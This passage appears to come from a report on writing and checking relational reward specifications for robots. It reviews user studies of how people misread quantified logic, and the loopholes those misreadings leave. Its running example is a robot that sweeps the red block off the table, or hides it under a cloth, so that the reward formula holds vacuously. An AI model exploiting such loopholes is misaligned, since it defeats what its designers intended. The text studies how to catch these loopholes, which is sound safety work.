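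Access-control policies resemble relational rewards because both are rules about kinds of entity and their attributes. PICK limits the number of people and documents so that a solver can compare any two policies, and the same would work for blocks. If the candidates were the original block formula and the repaired one, the tool could show a picture of a table with the red block missing. A designer who rejected that picture would be rejecting the original formula, without needing to know what vacuous truth is.

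The tool chooses its examples mainly from disagreements between candidates, so a loophole that all of them share may never appear. The examples also have to be small. Prasad and colleagues left out database queries partly because people struggle to judge a query's output without working through the tables behind it, and a formula about every object in a kitchen could be hard to judge for the same reason. An example built from ground atoms would also make a pressed block look like an ordinary stack.

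### Evidence on quantifiers

Most of the studies of readers concern temporal logic, and a relational reward such as "every red block is on a blue block" may be easier to understand than a formula about time. The best evidence on this comes from Alloy, a language for describing systems with relations and quantifiers. Its analyser generates small examples that satisfy a description.

Jovanovic and Sullivan (2024), in *Right or Wrong*, analysed 93,283 answers that beginners had submitted to an online Alloy tutor. Of the answers with quantifiers, 23.6% were correct, compared with 24.1% of those using temporal logic and 37.1% of relational formulas without quantifiers. Their counts imply that more than half of the quantified answers that compiled allowed at least one situation that the exercise was meant to rule out, which would be a potential loophole in a reward.

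Twenty beginners wrongly formalized "components built of dangerous parts are also dangerous" as a formula meaning that a component is dangerous if all of its parts are. Under this formula, a component with one dangerous part and one safe part can count as safe. A component with no parts has to count as dangerous, because "all of its parts are dangerous" is vacuously true of it.

These were students, and every failed try at a hard exercise added a wrong answer to the total. Counted by exercise attempted, across all kinds of logic, students got 31% right the first time and 67% in the end. After each wrong formula, the tutor showed a situation in which it differed from the correct one, which probably helped. But the tutor had a hidden correct formula to compare with, which the designer of a new reward doesn't have.

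People with more training also make mistakes. Siu and colleagues cite a study of students on a specification course who read Z, a language based on set theory and first-order logic. The students identified symbols correctly 89% of the time but interpreted logical implications correctly only 79% of the time. The "if, then" in the block formula is an implication of this kind. The objection therefore has little support, although none of these studies involved experienced engineers reviewing a relational reward.

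The Alloy research also complicates the advice to inspect the solution that takes the least effort. In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* (2017), Danas, Nelson and colleagues worked with students on an advanced logic course who had just used Alloy to describe how a program can free unused memory by counting the references to each memory cell. This method can miss unused cells that refer to one another in a loop, so the students had to write a condition that banned all such loops. Of 35 students who received only the smallest counterexamples, 28 switched back to the ordinary output. Three of the remaining seven wrote a correct condition, and another three banned only cells that referred to themselves, the kind of loop that the smallest examples showed. The largest counterexamples worked no better, and two of the 15 students who kept using them wrote a correct condition.

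A designer who sees the robot sweep the red block off the table might make the mistake of banning only sweeping, which leaves the robot free to hide the block under a cloth. It may help to also show the designer examples that the formula rejects. *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output* (Dyer, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) found that people understood a set of rules better when they also saw examples that broke them, while showing several valid examples at once had no clear effect.

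### The same flaw in code or in a network

None of these experiments had a group that reviewed reward code or a reward network, so they can't show whether people would miss more loopholes in either. The sweeping loophole can also occur in code. An engineer could write the original reward as a test that every detected red block is on a blue one, using Python's `all` function, which returns `True` for an empty list. A reviewer has to remember this, just as a reader of the formula has to remember vacuous truth. Readable code doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a loophole, as the `check_gate_passage` function in the Skiing reward showed.

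If a reward function written in code is short and uses only simple logic and arithmetic, a tool can translate it into a formula and run the same checks. If the function calls a physics engine, an engineer can search for bad cases in simulation, as Song and colleagues did, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist. For the block formula, by contrast, a solver can check all 26 arrangements and prove that the repaired version accepts only three.

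A reward network that scores pictures of the table contains no "for all" that would prompt a reviewer to check the empty case. Depending on its training images, it might score a table without a red block high or low, and reviewers would find out only if they tested such a picture. A program could search for high-scoring pictures, but a person would have to judge each one, and there is no short list of arrangements to check.
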